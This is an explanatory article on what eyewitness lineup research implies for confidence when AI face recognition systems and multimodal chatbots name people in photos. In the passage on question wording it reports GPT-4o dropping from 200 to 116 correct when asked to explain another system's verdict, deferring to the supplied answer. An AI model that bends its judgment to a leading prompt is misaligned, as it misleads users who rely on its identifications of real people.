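# Naming people in images: what eyewitness identification research implies for AI confidence

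## How witnesses and AI systems put a name to a face

In eyewitness identification, a witness to a crime tries to pick out the person they saw, either from photographs or in person. Psychologists have run experiments on it since the 1970s, largely because mistaken identifications have sent innocent people to prison. Software now does a similar job. Police forces search photographs against databases of faces, and members of the public ask chatbots who is in a picture. The software also makes mistakes. After the shooting at Bondi Beach in Sydney in December 2025, the chatbot Grok misnamed the bystander who had disarmed one of the gunmen. Researchers in the two fields often use different words for the same quantity, and the human procedure is easier to learn first.

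### The photo lineup

In a photo lineup, the police show a witness a set of photographs. One is of the suspect, whom investigators have some independent reason to think guilty. The rest are of fillers, people who look broadly similar and whom the police know to be innocent. Wixted and Mickes (2025), in *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, describe the recommended procedure. The lineup should include at least five fillers, and the administrator should be blind, which means not knowing which photograph is the suspect's. The instructions should warn the witness that the culprit may not be in the lineup, and the police should test a witness's memory of a suspect only once.

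The witness then picks a face or rejects the whole lineup, and immediately says how sure they are. In a field study with the Houston police, witnesses used a three-step scale from "weak tentative" to "positive". In their 2017 review, *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, John Wixted and Gary Wells call a first, uncontaminated test run this way "pristine". Their finding that confident witnesses are usually right holds only under such conditions.

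When a witness picks a filler, the police know the choice is wrong, so they don't arrest the filler, and they learn something about the witness's memory. If the witness picks the suspect, nobody outside the laboratory can tell directly whether the choice is right, because the police don't know whether the lineup is target-present (includes the culprit) or target-absent. Wixted and Mickes estimate from a statistical model that 65% of the Houston lineups had an innocent suspect.

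In a showup, the police present one person or one photograph, without fillers, and ask for a yes or no. A witness who has no useful memory and guesses from a fair six-person lineup will pick the suspect one time in six. In a showup, every guessed "yes" falls on the suspect, and the witness can't reveal the guessing by picking a filler.

### Match signals and thresholds

Psychologists usually describe the witness's decision with signal detection theory, a general account of how people make decisions from noisy evidence. Each face in the lineup produces a match signal, which is the strength of the resemblance between that face and the witness's memory. The culprit's face tends to produce a stronger signal than an innocent face does, but the two distributions overlap. In the simplest model the witness attends only to the strongest signal and compares it with a threshold *c*:

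choose the best-matching face if max(*x*₁, *x*₂, … *x*₆) > *c*; otherwise reject the lineup.

Confidence comes from the same signal. The witness has low, medium and high thresholds, and reports the confidence level that matches the highest threshold the signal exceeds.

The fitted values for Houston use a scale on which innocent faces have an average signal of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For lineups that showed all the photographs at once, Wixted and Mickes estimated the culprit's average signal at 2.93 and the three thresholds at 1.27, 1.73 and 2.28. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is called *d′*, or discriminability. A single innocent face exceeds the lowest threshold about 10% of the time and the highest about 1% of the time. In a target-absent lineup of six faces, however, the strongest signal exceeds the lowest threshold nearly half the time and the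 highest about 7% of the time.

A stricter threshold doesn't improve the witness's memory. It reduces false choices but increases missed culprits, and only a larger *d′* reduces both. The number of faces also matters, because the strongest signal from many innocent faces tends to be higher than the strongest from a few. If one stranger in 100,000 would clear some threshold, a search through 100,000 strangers has about a 63% chance of finding at least one who does, assuming the comparisons are independent.

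### Three routes from an image to a name

A face recognition system finds the face in an image, crops and straightens it, and passes the crop through a neural network trained on large collections of labelled faces. The network's output is an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers (Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2026, *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*). The system measures how similar two embeddings are and checks the result against a threshold. Comparing two photographs this way is called verification, and it has the same form as a showup. To find a name, the system compares the new face with every face in a gallery and takes the best match. *Unmasking Face Embeddings* (2026) uses the usual scoring for cases where the person may not be enrolled. The system should return the right name for someone on the watchlist and no name for a stranger, whose top score should fall below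 the threshold. Like the lineup rule, this combines a maximum with a threshold. If the operator removes the threshold, the search always returns somebody, and for a stranger that person is a look-alike. A gallery also has no fillers in the police sense. Anyone in it may be a real candidate for arrest or accusation, so a wrong match is not automatically harmless or visible.

Multimodal models, which take images as well as text and answer in text, have no gallery that anyone can inspect. They train on enormous numbers of images paired with words, including names, and learn which names go with which appearances. Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, showed models one face and asked which of four others was the same person, using celebrities the models could already name and computer-generated people they could not. An 8-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3-VL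 got 84% right on the celebrities and 66% on the unknown faces; the 2-billion version got 77% and 41%. When the researchers skipped the written answer and compared the smaller model's internal features directly, accuracy on the unknown faces rose to 71%. So the model had usable visual information that its answers did not reflect, and it did much better when a name was available as a shortcut. Models can also associate a name with a familiar picture as a whole. Bao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Mandela-Bench*, replaced public figures' faces in well-known photographs, and some models still named the original person.

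An assistant can also get a name from text, such as a caption, a post that shares the picture or a page that a search returns, and the face itself may contribute almost nothing. *As the Story Unfolds* (2026) studies a mild form of this in film, where a model has to work out characters' names from scenes in which other characters address them. The researchers note that some models may have been trained on the films, in which case a correct name could have come from memory instead.

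In practice the three routes mix, and the output rarely shows which one produced the name. *Seeing Candidates at Scale* (2026) describes two ways of finding leading election candidates in Instagram pictures. In one, software compared each detected face with reference portraits. In the other, the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether a given candidate was present. Because the second method includes the name in the question, it is closer to a showup than to a search.

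### What "confidence" refers to

For a face recognition system, confidence usually means the similarity score, which measures how close two faces are on a scale specific to that network. A score of 0.55 does not mean a 55% chance of being right, so forensic laboratories convert scores to likelihood ratios. Geradts (2026) describes this conversion in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*. The ratio compares how often a score occurs for two pictures of the same person with how often it occurs for pictures of two different people. At a ratio of 1,000, the score should be a thousand times as common when the pictures show the same person. The ratio is still not the probability that the name is right. If 10,000 people were equally plausible beforehand, a ratio of 1,000 for one of them leaves a probability of about 9%. The conversion can also work better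 for some people than others. When Geradts fitted a single conversion for everybody, it overstated the evidence for Indonesian faces and understated it for Northern European ones, with more than a factor of five between the two. Those faces were synthetic, and the size of the gap depended on the image generator, but the gap ran in the same general direction with real photographs.

A multimodal model assigns a probability to each piece of text as it writes. This probability measures how expected the text is, given the image and everything else in the conversation. A caption containing a name can raise that name's probability even if the face is unchanged, and the probability can fall merely because the model could have written the same name in several ways.

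Users more often see a percentage that the model has written out, which is text produced by the same process as the name. Estrada-Real, Alapatt and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition*, asked four open models to rate the similarity of two faces from 0 to 1, and the ratings came mostly in steps of 0.05. Öztürk and colleagues asked for a likelihood from 0 to 100, and one of their nine models gave only two different values. Scores this coarse leave few useful choices for a threshold.

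Finally, an assistant can express confidence through tone, as in the difference between "this is" and "this might be". Tone has no scale, and if the assistant has read a post, its tone may reflect the post's certainty more than anything in the image. In signal detection models, a witness's choice and confidence both come from the same match signal, which is why confidence can be informative about the choice. Nothing guarantees a similar link between an assistant's tone and the likeness of two faces, so each system has to be tested for it.

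### How multimodal models compare with dedicated systems

Most of the evidence concerns verification, which means judging whether two pictures show the same person, rather than naming. An early test by Narayan, VS and Patel (2025), *FaceXBench*, was broader, with 5,000 multiple-choice questions on topics from age to crowd counting. GPT-4o scored 50% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 54%, against 25% for guessing. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025) made the first comparison using the face recognition field's own tests, in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*. They took six standard sets of face pairs, half of them showing the same person, and asked open models for a yes or no. The best model, Qwen2-VL-7B, averaged 81.1%, and a dedicated system averaged 97.3%. Several models scored 50%, the same as chance. The best model reached 93% on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), an old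 and fairly easy set, but only 66% on pairs taken up to 30 years apart, where the dedicated system scored 98%. People are not especially good at this either. *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, a study of human face matching, puts average accuracy on unfamiliar faces at 60% to 90% in laboratory tests, with both pictures in view.

Newer results are less one-sided. Öztürk and colleagues still found that no open model of up to 8 billion parameters came close to the dedicated systems. Elobaid (2026), in *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*, measured 90% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 70% to 76% for three small open models. In August 2026, Estrada-Real and colleagues ran larger open models on 200,000 LFW pairs. The table gives the equal error rate (the error at the threshold where false matches and misses are equally common) and the share of true matches missed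 under two stricter limits on false matches.

| System | Equal error rate | Threshold at that point | Missed at 1 false match in 1,000 | Missed at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaFace (dedicated) | 5.6% | 0.09 | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| Gemma 4, 31B | 1.3% | 0.55 | 6.9% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-VL, 8B | 1.5% | 0.77 | 15.5% | 42.7% |
| Ovis 2.6, 30B | 3.0% | 0.82 | 36.9% | 65.2% |

Gemma beats the dedicated system overall but does much worse than it at the strictest setting. Searching a large gallery requires that setting because, as noted, each stranger in the gallery is another chance for a false match.

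The 5.6% for AdaFace looks too high, though. Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models*, found that the same system recognised over 99% of true matches on closely cropped LFW faces at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. AdaFace's misses in the table barely change as the threshold tightens, as one would expect if the software had cropped badly, or picked the wrong face, in a fixed share of the images. Preparation can make that much difference. In *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition* (2026), another dedicated network, ArcFace, scored 82% on LFW with an older set of embeddings and 99% with properly aligned ones. LFW also consists of news photographs, many of them of famous people, and Shahgir and colleagues' results suggest that this inflates a multimodal model's score. Gemma's lower overall error rate is therefore weak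 evidence that it compares strangers better than a well-run dedicated system does.

Sony and colleagues also gave GPT-4o and xAI's Grok-4 the 4,000 pairs that AdaFace had found hardest. GPT-4o got 74% right, Grok-4 59% and AdaFace 42%. This ranking is unsurprising, since the pairs were chosen for being hard for AdaFace. Grok-4 accepted 91% of the true pairs but rejected only 26% of the false ones, much as a witness with a very low threshold would.

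### Estimator and system variables

Wells proposed in 1978 that researchers sort the influences on a witness by whether the justice system can control them. System variables are the ones it can control, such as the choice of fillers or the wording of the instructions. Estimator variables, such as distance, lighting and how long the culprit was in view, are part of the event itself, so investigators can only estimate their effect afterwards.

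Viewing distance is a standard estimator variable. In a laboratory study of 6,230 people that Wixted and Mickes reanalyse, simulated distances ranged from 10 to 210 feet, and witnesses at long distances made far fewer high-confidence identifications. The way the police present the photographs is a system variable. In the same study, *d′* was 1.96 when witnesses saw all the faces together and 1.69 when they saw them one at a time. The Houston estimates were also higher when witnesses saw the faces together (2.93 versus 2.03).

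Image quality is the obvious estimator variable for software. With the threshold set in each condition to allow 1 false match in 1,000, the commercial forensic system that Geradts tested missed 13% of true matches on good images, 17% on stills degraded to look like security-camera footage and 44% on simulated video. An investigator who receives a blurred clip cannot control how it was recorded, but for whoever buys and mounts the cameras, blur is a system variable.

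The threshold, the gallery and the software's settings are all system variables, and some are easy to overlook. Geradts's commercial system found no face in 22% of the images at its default minimum face size, and lowering the minimum reduced that to 3%. An evaluation using the default would have dropped most of the difficult pictures without anyone noticing.

The wording of the question also affects a multimodal model's answers. Sony and colleagues showed GPT-4o 200 pairs of faces, half of which AdaFace had misjudged. GPT-4o got all 200 right when asked neutrally whether the two images showed the same person. It got 116 right when the question gave AdaFace's score and verdict and asked it to explain that verdict. All 84 errors were on pairs AdaFace had misjudged.

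## When a witness's confidence predicts accuracy

If a witness's choice and confidence come from the same match signal, confident witnesses should be right more often than hesitant ones. For many years, experiments seemed to show otherwise, and American courts responded. In 2005, the Supreme Court of Georgia told trial judges to stop inviting jurors to weigh a witness's certainty. New Jersey later adopted a jury instruction that confidence is "generally an unreliable indicator of accuracy".

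### Why confidence looked nearly worthless

Wrongful convictions were part of the reason. According to Wixted and Wells's 2017 review, *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, DNA tests had overturned 349 convictions in the United States by 2016, and mistaken eyewitnesses had contributed to more than 70% of them. The law professor Brandon Garrett examined the trials and found that the mistaken witnesses had been highly confident in court.

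In the best-known case, Jennifer Thompson confidently identified Ronald Cotton at his 1985 trial as the man who had raped her, and he spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. When she first identified him, from photographs, she hesitated for nearly five minutes and then said, "I think this is the guy." Her certainty grew after the police told her that she had chosen well. The case is good evidence against trusting a witness's confidence in court, but little evidence against trusting confidence at the first test, because Thompson's was low then.

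The other reason was statistical. Early researchers scored each decision as 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, and correlated the scores with the witnesses' confidence ratings. The correlations mostly fell between 0 and 0.20. These analyses pooled witnesses who had picked someone with witnesses who had rejected the lineup. In 1995 Sporer, Penrod, Read and Cutler combined 30 experiments and looked separately at the witnesses who had picked someone. Their average correlation was 0.41, which is respectable for psychology. Later papers often cited the same analysis as proof that the relationship was weak.

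A year later, Juslin, Olsson and Winman showed that correlation was the wrong measure. Suppose half of a group of witnesses say they are 60% sure and the other half say 80%, and exactly 60% and 80% of them turn out to be right. Their confidence matches their accuracy perfectly, yet the correlation is only 0.22. If the two halves instead say 10% and 90%, and are right exactly that often, the correlation is 0.80. When confidence matches accuracy perfectly, the correlation equals the standard deviation of the confidence ratings divided by the standard deviation of the accuracy scores. It therefore depends heavily on how widely the witnesses' ratings are spread, which doesn't matter to a jury. A jury with one witness needs to know how often witnesses with that level of confidence are right.

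### Computing accuracy at each level of confidence

Researchers then began to plot the share of correct choices at each level of confidence. In a typical calibration study, by Brewer and Wells in 2006, witnesses who were 0% to 20% confident were right 27% of the time, and those who were 90% to 100% confident were right 85% of the time. The most confident witnesses were arguably still overconfident. Yet the correlations between confidence and accuracy in the same experiment were only 0.32 and 0.36.

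That 85% counts every choice of a filler as an error. A court, however, only ever meets witnesses who picked the suspect. In 2015 Laura Mickes therefore proposed plotting accuracy for choices of a suspect alone. At confidence level *c*,

accuracy = *G* / (*G* + *I*),

where *G* is the number of guilty suspects whom witnesses chose in target-present lineups with confidence *c*, and *I* is the number of innocent suspects whom witnesses chose in target-absent lineups with the same confidence. Most experiments have no designated innocent suspect, since nobody in a target-absent lineup is under real suspicion. Researchers then take all the choices from target-absent lineups and divide by the number of faces, on the assumption that in a fair lineup an innocent suspect attracts no more than an equal share.

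The laboratory study of viewing distance by Ayala, Smith and Wells, with 6,230 people, shows how this works. The table uses Wixted and Mickes's counts for lineups in which the witness saw all six faces together. There were 1,390 target-present and 1,383 target-absent trials, so close to equal that the raw counts can be used without adjustment. The last column uses the older method, which counts every choice of a filler as wrong.

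| Confidence | Guilty suspect chosen | Filler chosen, target-present | Anyone chosen, target-absent | Estimated innocent suspects (previous column ÷ 6) | Accuracy of suspect choices | Accuracy of all choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–60) | 262 | 151 | 388 | 64.7 | 80% | 33% |
| Medium (70–80) | 219 | 43 | 120 | 20.0 | 92% | 57% |
| High (90–100) | 414 | 17 | 52 | 8.7 | 98% | 86% |

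For high confidence the calculation is 414 / (414 + 8.7), or 98%. The witnesses who saw the faces one at a time did slightly worse. Their trials were less evenly split (2,120 target-present and 1,337 target-absent), so the calculation uses rates instead of counts and gives 79%, 89% and 96%.

The 80% accuracy at low confidence is less impressive than it looks. If half the lineups contain the culprit and all are fair, witnesses guessing at random would pick guilty and innocent suspects equally often, so accuracy would be 50%. This baseline changes with the share of lineups that contain the culprit.

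The division by six also matters a great deal. If the innocent suspect resembled the culprit and drew half of the target-absent choices, accuracy would fall to 94% at high confidence and 57% at low confidence, even if nobody's confidence changed. The 98% depends heavily on the fillers, because most witnesses who are confident but wrong pick a filler rather than the innocent suspect. Face recognition systems and chatbots have no fillers, so the comparable human figure is the 86% in the last column.

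Wixted and Wells recomputed older results in the new way, using the original data from three of the 30 experiments in the 1995 analysis. The correlations averaged 0.37, close to those in the other experiments, but witnesses who chose the suspect were correct 61% of the time at the lowest confidence and 97% at the highest. Across 15 later studies that used a 100-point scale, the averages were 64% and 97%. Low-confidence accuracy ranged from 38% to 83% between studies, while high-confidence accuracy stayed between 94% and 99.7%.

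### The 2017 claim and its conditions

Wixted and Wells concluded from these results that confidence and accuracy are strongly related in adults, and that a suspect identification made with high confidence is "remarkably accurate". The claim covers only a first, uncontaminated test in which the lineup contains one suspect, the suspect does not stand out, the witness is warned that the culprit may be absent, the administrator does not know who the suspect is, and the witness states their confidence immediately.

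Every man in the photo lineup that Thompson saw was a suspect, so the police would not have recognised any choice she made as wrong. Police can test whether a suspect stands out by showing the lineup to people who have read the witness's description but did not see the crime. These people should be unable to pick out the suspect.

Wixted and Wells hold that a low-confidence identification is error-prone no matter how well or badly the police ran the procedure.

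Most of the direct evidence on what happens when a condition fails comes from lineups in which the suspect stands out. In an experiment by Wetmore and colleagues, witnesses who gave the top confidence rating were right 100% of the time with fair lineups and 80% of the time with biased ones. Colloff, Wade and Strange gave the culprit a distinctive feature such as a black eye. High-confidence accuracy was about 66% when only the suspect in the lineup had the feature, and about 86% when every face had it or the researchers covered that area on every face. Even 86% is well below the usual 95% or more, and Wixted and Wells could not explain why fair lineups had done so badly. They found no detailed studies of how failures of the other conditions affect high-confidence accuracy, so the claim does not extend to those cases.

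A lineup can easily become unfair when the police find their suspect through a picture. Michael McAlister spent 29 years in prison for a sexual assault committed by a man who looked strikingly like him. He had become a suspect because he resembled a composite sketch made with the victim's help. Anyone investigators find by comparing faces with a security-camera image will also resemble the culprit, guilty or not, and a witness may then sincerely recognise them. Wixted and Wells recommend choosing fillers who also resemble the image, so fillers matched only to a verbal description are not enough when the suspect came from a face recognition search.

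In most of the unfair lineups that Wixted and Wells reviewed, confident witnesses were still right more often than hesitant ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications, Researchers Find* summarises a commentary by Laura Mickes, Steven Clark and Scott Gronlund, who argued that a jury may learn more from the witness's confidence than from knowing whether the conditions were pristine. The data support a weaker version of this claim, that a jury can still rank witnesses by confidence after a poor procedure but can no longer assume that the most confident ones are 95% accurate.

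### Poor views and rarer confidence

All five conditions concern the police procedure. None covers how well the witness saw the culprit, which is the subject of most of the later dispute. Psychologists have long held that a poor view weakens the link between confidence and accuracy because witnesses cannot tell how poor their memory is. They call this the optimality hypothesis. Wixted and his collaborators instead think that witnesses know when they had a bad view and become more cautious, so high confidence becomes rarer but stays accurate.

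The second idea has a precise form in signal detection theory. On the scale where innocent faces average 0 and the culprit's face averages *d′*, both with a standard deviation of 1, a signal of strength *x* is exp(*d′x* − *d′*²/2) times as likely to come from the culprit as from an innocent face. A witness who wants this likelihood ratio to reach some fixed value *K* before claiming high confidence needs a threshold of

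*x* = *d′*/2 + ln(*K*)/*d′*.

If *K* = 20 and memory is good (*d′* = 3), the threshold for a confident choice is 2.5, and the culprit's face exceeds it 69% of the time. At *d′* = 2 the threshold is still 2.5, but the culprit's face exceeds it only 31% of the time. At *d′* = 1 the threshold rises to 3.5, and the culprit's face exceeds it less than 1% of the time. If the witness requires only that the culprit be the likelier source (*K* = 1), the threshold for making any choice at all is *d′*/2, which falls as memory gets worse. The two thresholds should therefore spread apart under poor conditions, with more weak guesses and fewer confident choices.

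Wixted and Mickes found that witnesses in Ayala's data became more cautious about expressing high confidence as viewing distance increased, without needing to be told. About 33% of participants chose a suspect with high confidence at 10 feet, but fewer than 3% did at 210 feet. The accuracy of these high-confidence choices hardly changed over most of that range. It dropped to 89% at 210 feet, but that figure is based on only 33 choices, compared with more than 400 at 10 feet. A face recognition system's threshold, by contrast, stays where the operator set it regardless of image quality.

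Other experiments support the theory less well. Lockamyeir and colleagues tested 3,762 people at simulated distances of 3, 10 and 20 metres. At 3 metres, about 97% of confident suspect choices were correct. At 20 metres, where memory was barely better than chance (*d′* = 0.29), the figure was 63%. Wixted and Mickes reply that the 63% is based on only 19 suspect choices among 1,194 people, and that a few participants who weren't trying could have produced it.

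The reply is weaker than the number 19 suggests, because that number includes an estimate of how many innocent suspects were identified. If 63% of the 19 were guilty, about seven were innocent, and each of those represents six real choices from target-absent lineups. So roughly 42 people confidently chose somebody when the culprit wasn't there, which is hard to attribute to a few careless participants. The theory implies that witnesses with so little memory will almost never be confident. Those who are confident anyway have probably misjudged their memory, so we would expect many of them to be wrong.

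Giacona, Lampinen and Anastasi raised a different objection, using records from the Houston police field study. Among confident witnesses who chose someone from the lineup, 87% of those with a good view chose the suspect, compared with 71% of those with a poor view. The rest chose fillers. They concluded that a poor view reduces accuracy even in highly confident witnesses. But a suspect may be innocent, and a rise in filler choices need not mean a similar rise in choices of innocent suspects. Wixted and Mickes found conditions in Ayala's laboratory data that gave nearly the same percentages, 88% for distances of 10 and 60 feet combined and 73% for 110 and 160 feet. There they could also check who was guilty, and confident suspect choices were accurate 98% and 96% of the time. This answers the objection well if the Houston lineups were fair. For a system without fillers, however, all the extra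 mistakes made in poor conditions would count against its accuracy.

The limits of this claim are still unknown. Nyman and colleagues tested people outdoors at 5 to 110 metres and found that confidence predicted accuracy up to 40 metres, and that confident choices were rare at greater distances. Wixted and Mickes accept that the relationship may break down as *d′* approaches zero. They add that the evidence for a breakdown comes from mock crimes in which few choices were confident and participants could not opt out, whereas a real witness can tell the police that they never got a good look.

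### Children and adults with very weak memories

In *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration*, Moore, Zwemer and colleagues (2025) used virtual reality headsets to show 842 children aged 5 to 13 and 213 adults a video of two men stealing a woman's bags. The men's faces were in view for either 6 or 34 seconds. Each participant then saw one target-present and one target-absent lineup, and rated their confidence on a four-point emoji scale from "very unsure" to "very sure".

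Memory was poor in every group, with *d′* between 0.14 and 0.66. When the culprit was in the lineup, participants picked him only 12% to 24% of the time, compared with about 46% in a typical laboratory study. The children made 22 "very sure" choices of the culprit and 102 "very sure" choices from target-absent lineups. Dividing the 102 by six gives 17, which makes their accuracy 56% (22 of 39), a little better than chance. The older children reached about 70%, though on very few choices. The adults made only eight "very sure" choices, all of fillers.

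The longer exposure did not measurably improve memory, so the experiment cannot show how a brief view affects confidence. It does show that being "very sure" can be almost useless as a sign of accuracy when memory is this weak, at least in young children. Wixted and Wells had limited their claim to adults. Hardly any adults in this experiment were very sure, which mostly fits their theory, but eight choices are too few to support a stronger conclusion.

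Moore and colleagues also point out that supporters of the theory have not said how weak a memory must be before confidence stops predicting accuracy, and that nobody can measure a witness's *d′* in a real case. Confident witnesses have also fallen short of "remarkably accurate" in conditions that are far from extreme, including a delay of ten minutes and an age over 30. Part of the disagreement is over what that phrase means, which Moore and colleagues take to be at least 95%. An earlier study by Winsor and colleagues found high-confidence accuracy of 87% in children aged 4 to 6, 91% at ages 7 to 9 and 97% from 10 to 17. Winsor's team called all three figures high, but the first two fall below Moore's standard. The percentage is therefore more useful than a word like "high" to someone deciding whether to act on an identification.

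### Confidence in real cases

Some of the strongest criticism concerns applying experimental results in trials. Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues (2020), in *Convicting with confidence?*, accept that low initial confidence is a warning and that high initial confidence can be informative, but they object to the idea that initial confidence outweighs everything else. They cite Wixted's testimony at a 2019 trial in New York that it is the most important factor in judging whether an identification is reliable.

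The history of the exonerations is less clear than the Cotton case suggests. Wixted and Wells, citing Garrett's book, wrote that in most exonerations involving misidentification, the witness had low confidence at first. Garrett, a co-author of the 2020 paper, disagrees with that reading. He had trial records for 161 cases of mistaken identification. In 34 of them, the witness said at trial that they had been unsure at first. In 64, the witness had earlier picked someone else or nobody. Only four cases had a complete recording of the identification procedure. For most of the rest, nobody knows how confident the witness was at the start. Wixted and Mickes point out that confident errors on a first test are hard to find among the exonerations, but they would be hard to find regardless, because so few records of first tests exist.

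It can also be hard to tell which test came first. Berkowitz and colleagues looked at 703 exonerations in which a mistaken witness had helped to convict. In 321 of them, an eyewitness's memory had first made the person a suspect, for instance because the victim saw him in the street and called the police. A lineup held after that is a second look at the same face. Sauer, Palmer and Brewer, whom Berkowitz and colleagues quote, warned in 2019 that a long delay or very dim light may combine with a witness's assumption that the culprit is in the lineup, and affect both choices and confidence unpredictably. They also doubted that anyone can be certain a real procedure was free of bias. These arguments don't undermine the laboratory curve, but they mean that a court must establish the conditions in each case before applying a percentage from it.

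How well confidence predicts accuracy also depends on the witness. In research by Grabman and colleagues that the same critics cite, people who are poor at recognising faces were right only about 60% of the time when they said they were 100% confident. Correct choices also tend to be faster, but Carlson, Lockamyeir and colleagues found in *Comparing the strength of the confidence-accuracy versus response time-accuracy relationship* (2025) that confidence predicted accuracy better than speed did. In the first of their main experiments, accuracy rose from 64% at the lowest confidence to 96% at the highest, but only from 78% for the slowest choices to 91% for the fastest.

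### Faces of another race

People tend to recognise faces of their own race better than others, and Thompson, who was White, had misidentified a Black man. If witnesses lowered their confidence enough to account for this, their confident choices would be equally accurate for faces of their own race and of other races. Töredi, Mansour and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Eyewitness Confidence Calibration Vary by Target Race?*, in which 202 White and 203 Asian participants watched videos of White and Asian thieves and then saw the lineup faces one at a time.

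When White participants were more than 90% confident, the interval for their accuracy was 95% to 99% with White targets and 82% to 93% with the Asian target. When their confidence was low, the interval was 76% to 83% with White targets and 58% to 69% with the Asian target. Asian participants recognised both groups about equally well, perhaps because most of them lived in the United States and saw White faces every day.

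The result is suggestive, but the evidence is thin. There were only two Asian targets, and the researchers dropped one from the main analysis because his target-absent lineup was biased. Even the fairer of the two Asian lineups had the equivalent of only about 2.4 plausible faces, compared with 3.5 and 4.1 for the White lineups. The difference may therefore have come from one man's face, or from the people used in his place, as much as from race. Summary measures of calibration over the whole confidence scale also showed no significant difference. Töredi and colleagues call for replication with fairer lineups before courts change anything.

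### Showups

High confidence has usually been a weaker sign of accuracy when the witness sees the suspect without fillers. Earlier studies of live showups found 75% to 90% accuracy in confident witnesses. In a field experiment with an especially suggestive procedure, the suspect stood next to a police officer with his hands placed as if in handcuffs, and half of the false identifications were made with high confidence. One explanation is that a lineup helps witnesses see which features all the faces share, such as short dark hair, and disregard them. A witness who sees only one face may treat those features as evidence that the suspect is the culprit. Colloff and Wixted tested this by surrounding the suspect's photograph with other faces that the witness was not allowed to choose, and high-confidence identifications became more accurate.

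*Predicting accuracy in eyewitness showups* (Mickes, Amendola and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results with live people. At a science festival in Bristol, visitors watched an actor for ten seconds from 12 feet away. Five minutes later they saw either the same actor in different clothes or a different actor of the same sex and race. All 72 people who said it was "definitely" the same person were right. Of the 36 who were less sure, 29 were right. But the task was easy (*d′* = 2.58). The delay was short, the actor stood at the same distance both times, and no police officer stood beside the suspect.

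The second half of the study used 153 real showups from Denver and Hartford, Connecticut. Nobody could be certain who was guilty, so two retired prosecutors rated the strength of the other evidence in each case. After the researchers set aside 11 ambiguous cases, the rest divided as follows.

| Witness's answer | Weak other evidence | Strong other evidence | Share strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not the person | 13 | 4 | 24% |
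| Possibly | 6 | 4 | 40% |
| Probably | 1 | 35 | 97% |
| Definitely | 7 | 72 | 91% |

Cases with more confident witnesses were clearly stronger overall, but cases in which the witness said "definitely" were no stronger than those in which the witness said "probably". In seven cases a witness was certain and the other evidence was weak. The percentages are not accuracy rates, because there can be little evidence against a guilty person and a good deal against an innocent one. The ratings also may not be fully independent of the witness, since two of the six categories on the prosecutors' scale cover the witness's characteristics and information about the identification. The safest conclusion is that confidence in a live showup is informative when officers avoid suggestion. The accuracy of the most confident witnesses will depend on how well they saw the culprit and how the police present the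 suspect.

### When the witness says no

Confidence usually predicts accuracy less well when witnesses reject a lineup than when they choose someone. In Ayala's lineups that showed all the faces together, the culprit was absent from 823 (74%) of the 1,107 lineups that witnesses rejected. Confidence in a rejection is informative only if surer witnesses are right more often than that average. Carlson and colleagues compared the lowest and highest accuracy along the confidence scale in each of four experiments, which differed in how long or how clearly people had seen the face.

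| Experiment | Choices of a suspect | Rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot (showups only) | 61–95% | 73–94% |
| 1 (1 or 5 seconds; showups and lineups) | 64–96% | 77–92% |
| 2 (1 or 5 seconds; showups and lineups) | 66–93% | 74–81% |
| 3 (clear, blurry or grainy picture; showups and lineups) | 69–93% | 60–73% |

The range for rejections is narrower every time, and in the second and third experiments even the best rejections were far less reliable than the most confident choices. The gap between rejections and choices was smallest in the pilot, which had no lineups. Confidence in a rejection also predicted accuracy in the Bristol showups, where 92% of people who said that this was "definitely" a different person were right, against 63% of those who were less sure. This is probably because a witness at a showup is judging one face, and a very poor match is good evidence that it belongs to someone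 else. A witness who rejects a lineup must rule out six faces and give a single confidence rating for all of them.

When a witness's memory is weak enough, a confident rejection of a lineup does not indicate whether the culprit is absent. The children in Moore and colleagues' experiment were "very sure" of 206 rejections, but the culprit was in the lineup for 110 of them.

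## Building a test in which the right answer may be nobody

A test of a naming system needs some pictures for which every name is wrong. In the viewing-distance experiment, when witnesses saw all six faces together, 64% picked the culprit from target-present lineups and 15% picked a filler. From target-absent lineups, 40% picked somebody. Using only target-present lineups would have missed those errors.

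A test made up of celebrity photographs has the same weakness. Every picture has a correct name, so a system can only gain by guessing, and one that declines when unsure loses marks. Neither system's score predicts how it will respond when a user uploads a picture of a neighbour.

Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel avoided this problem because half of their face pairs showed two different people. One model, LLaVA-v1.5-7B, scored 50.00% on all six sets of pairs, which almost certainly means it gave the same answer every time. If that answer was yes, it would have scored 100% on a test with only matching pairs.

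Engineers who test face search score the two kinds of trial separately. NIST, the US standards institute, runs a large public evaluation of face recognition. Its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) defines the miss rate on searches for people who are in the gallery and the false-positive rate on searches for people who are not.

Algorithms can do very well on the first kind of search. In *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026), who works at NIST, describes putting his own 2004 portrait into a gallery with 12 million other people and searching for it with ten algorithms. They ranked it first, with high scores, when he searched with a photograph from 2021 and even with one in full profile. He adds that a leading algorithm will always succeed under certain conditions, one of which is that the gallery contains the person. His demonstration does not show what the same algorithms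 return for somebody who isn't in the gallery.

### Trial types

| Trial | Right answer | What a wrong name suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Public figure the system knows | That person's name | It confuses known people |
| Stranger | No name | It guesses when it has nothing to go on |
| Look-alike of a public figure | No name | It treats resemblance as identity |
| Synthetic face | No name | It guesses, as with a stranger |
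| Degraded picture | The right name or none; for a stranger, none | It guesses from weak evidence |
| Masked face | No name | It relies on clothing, setting or text |

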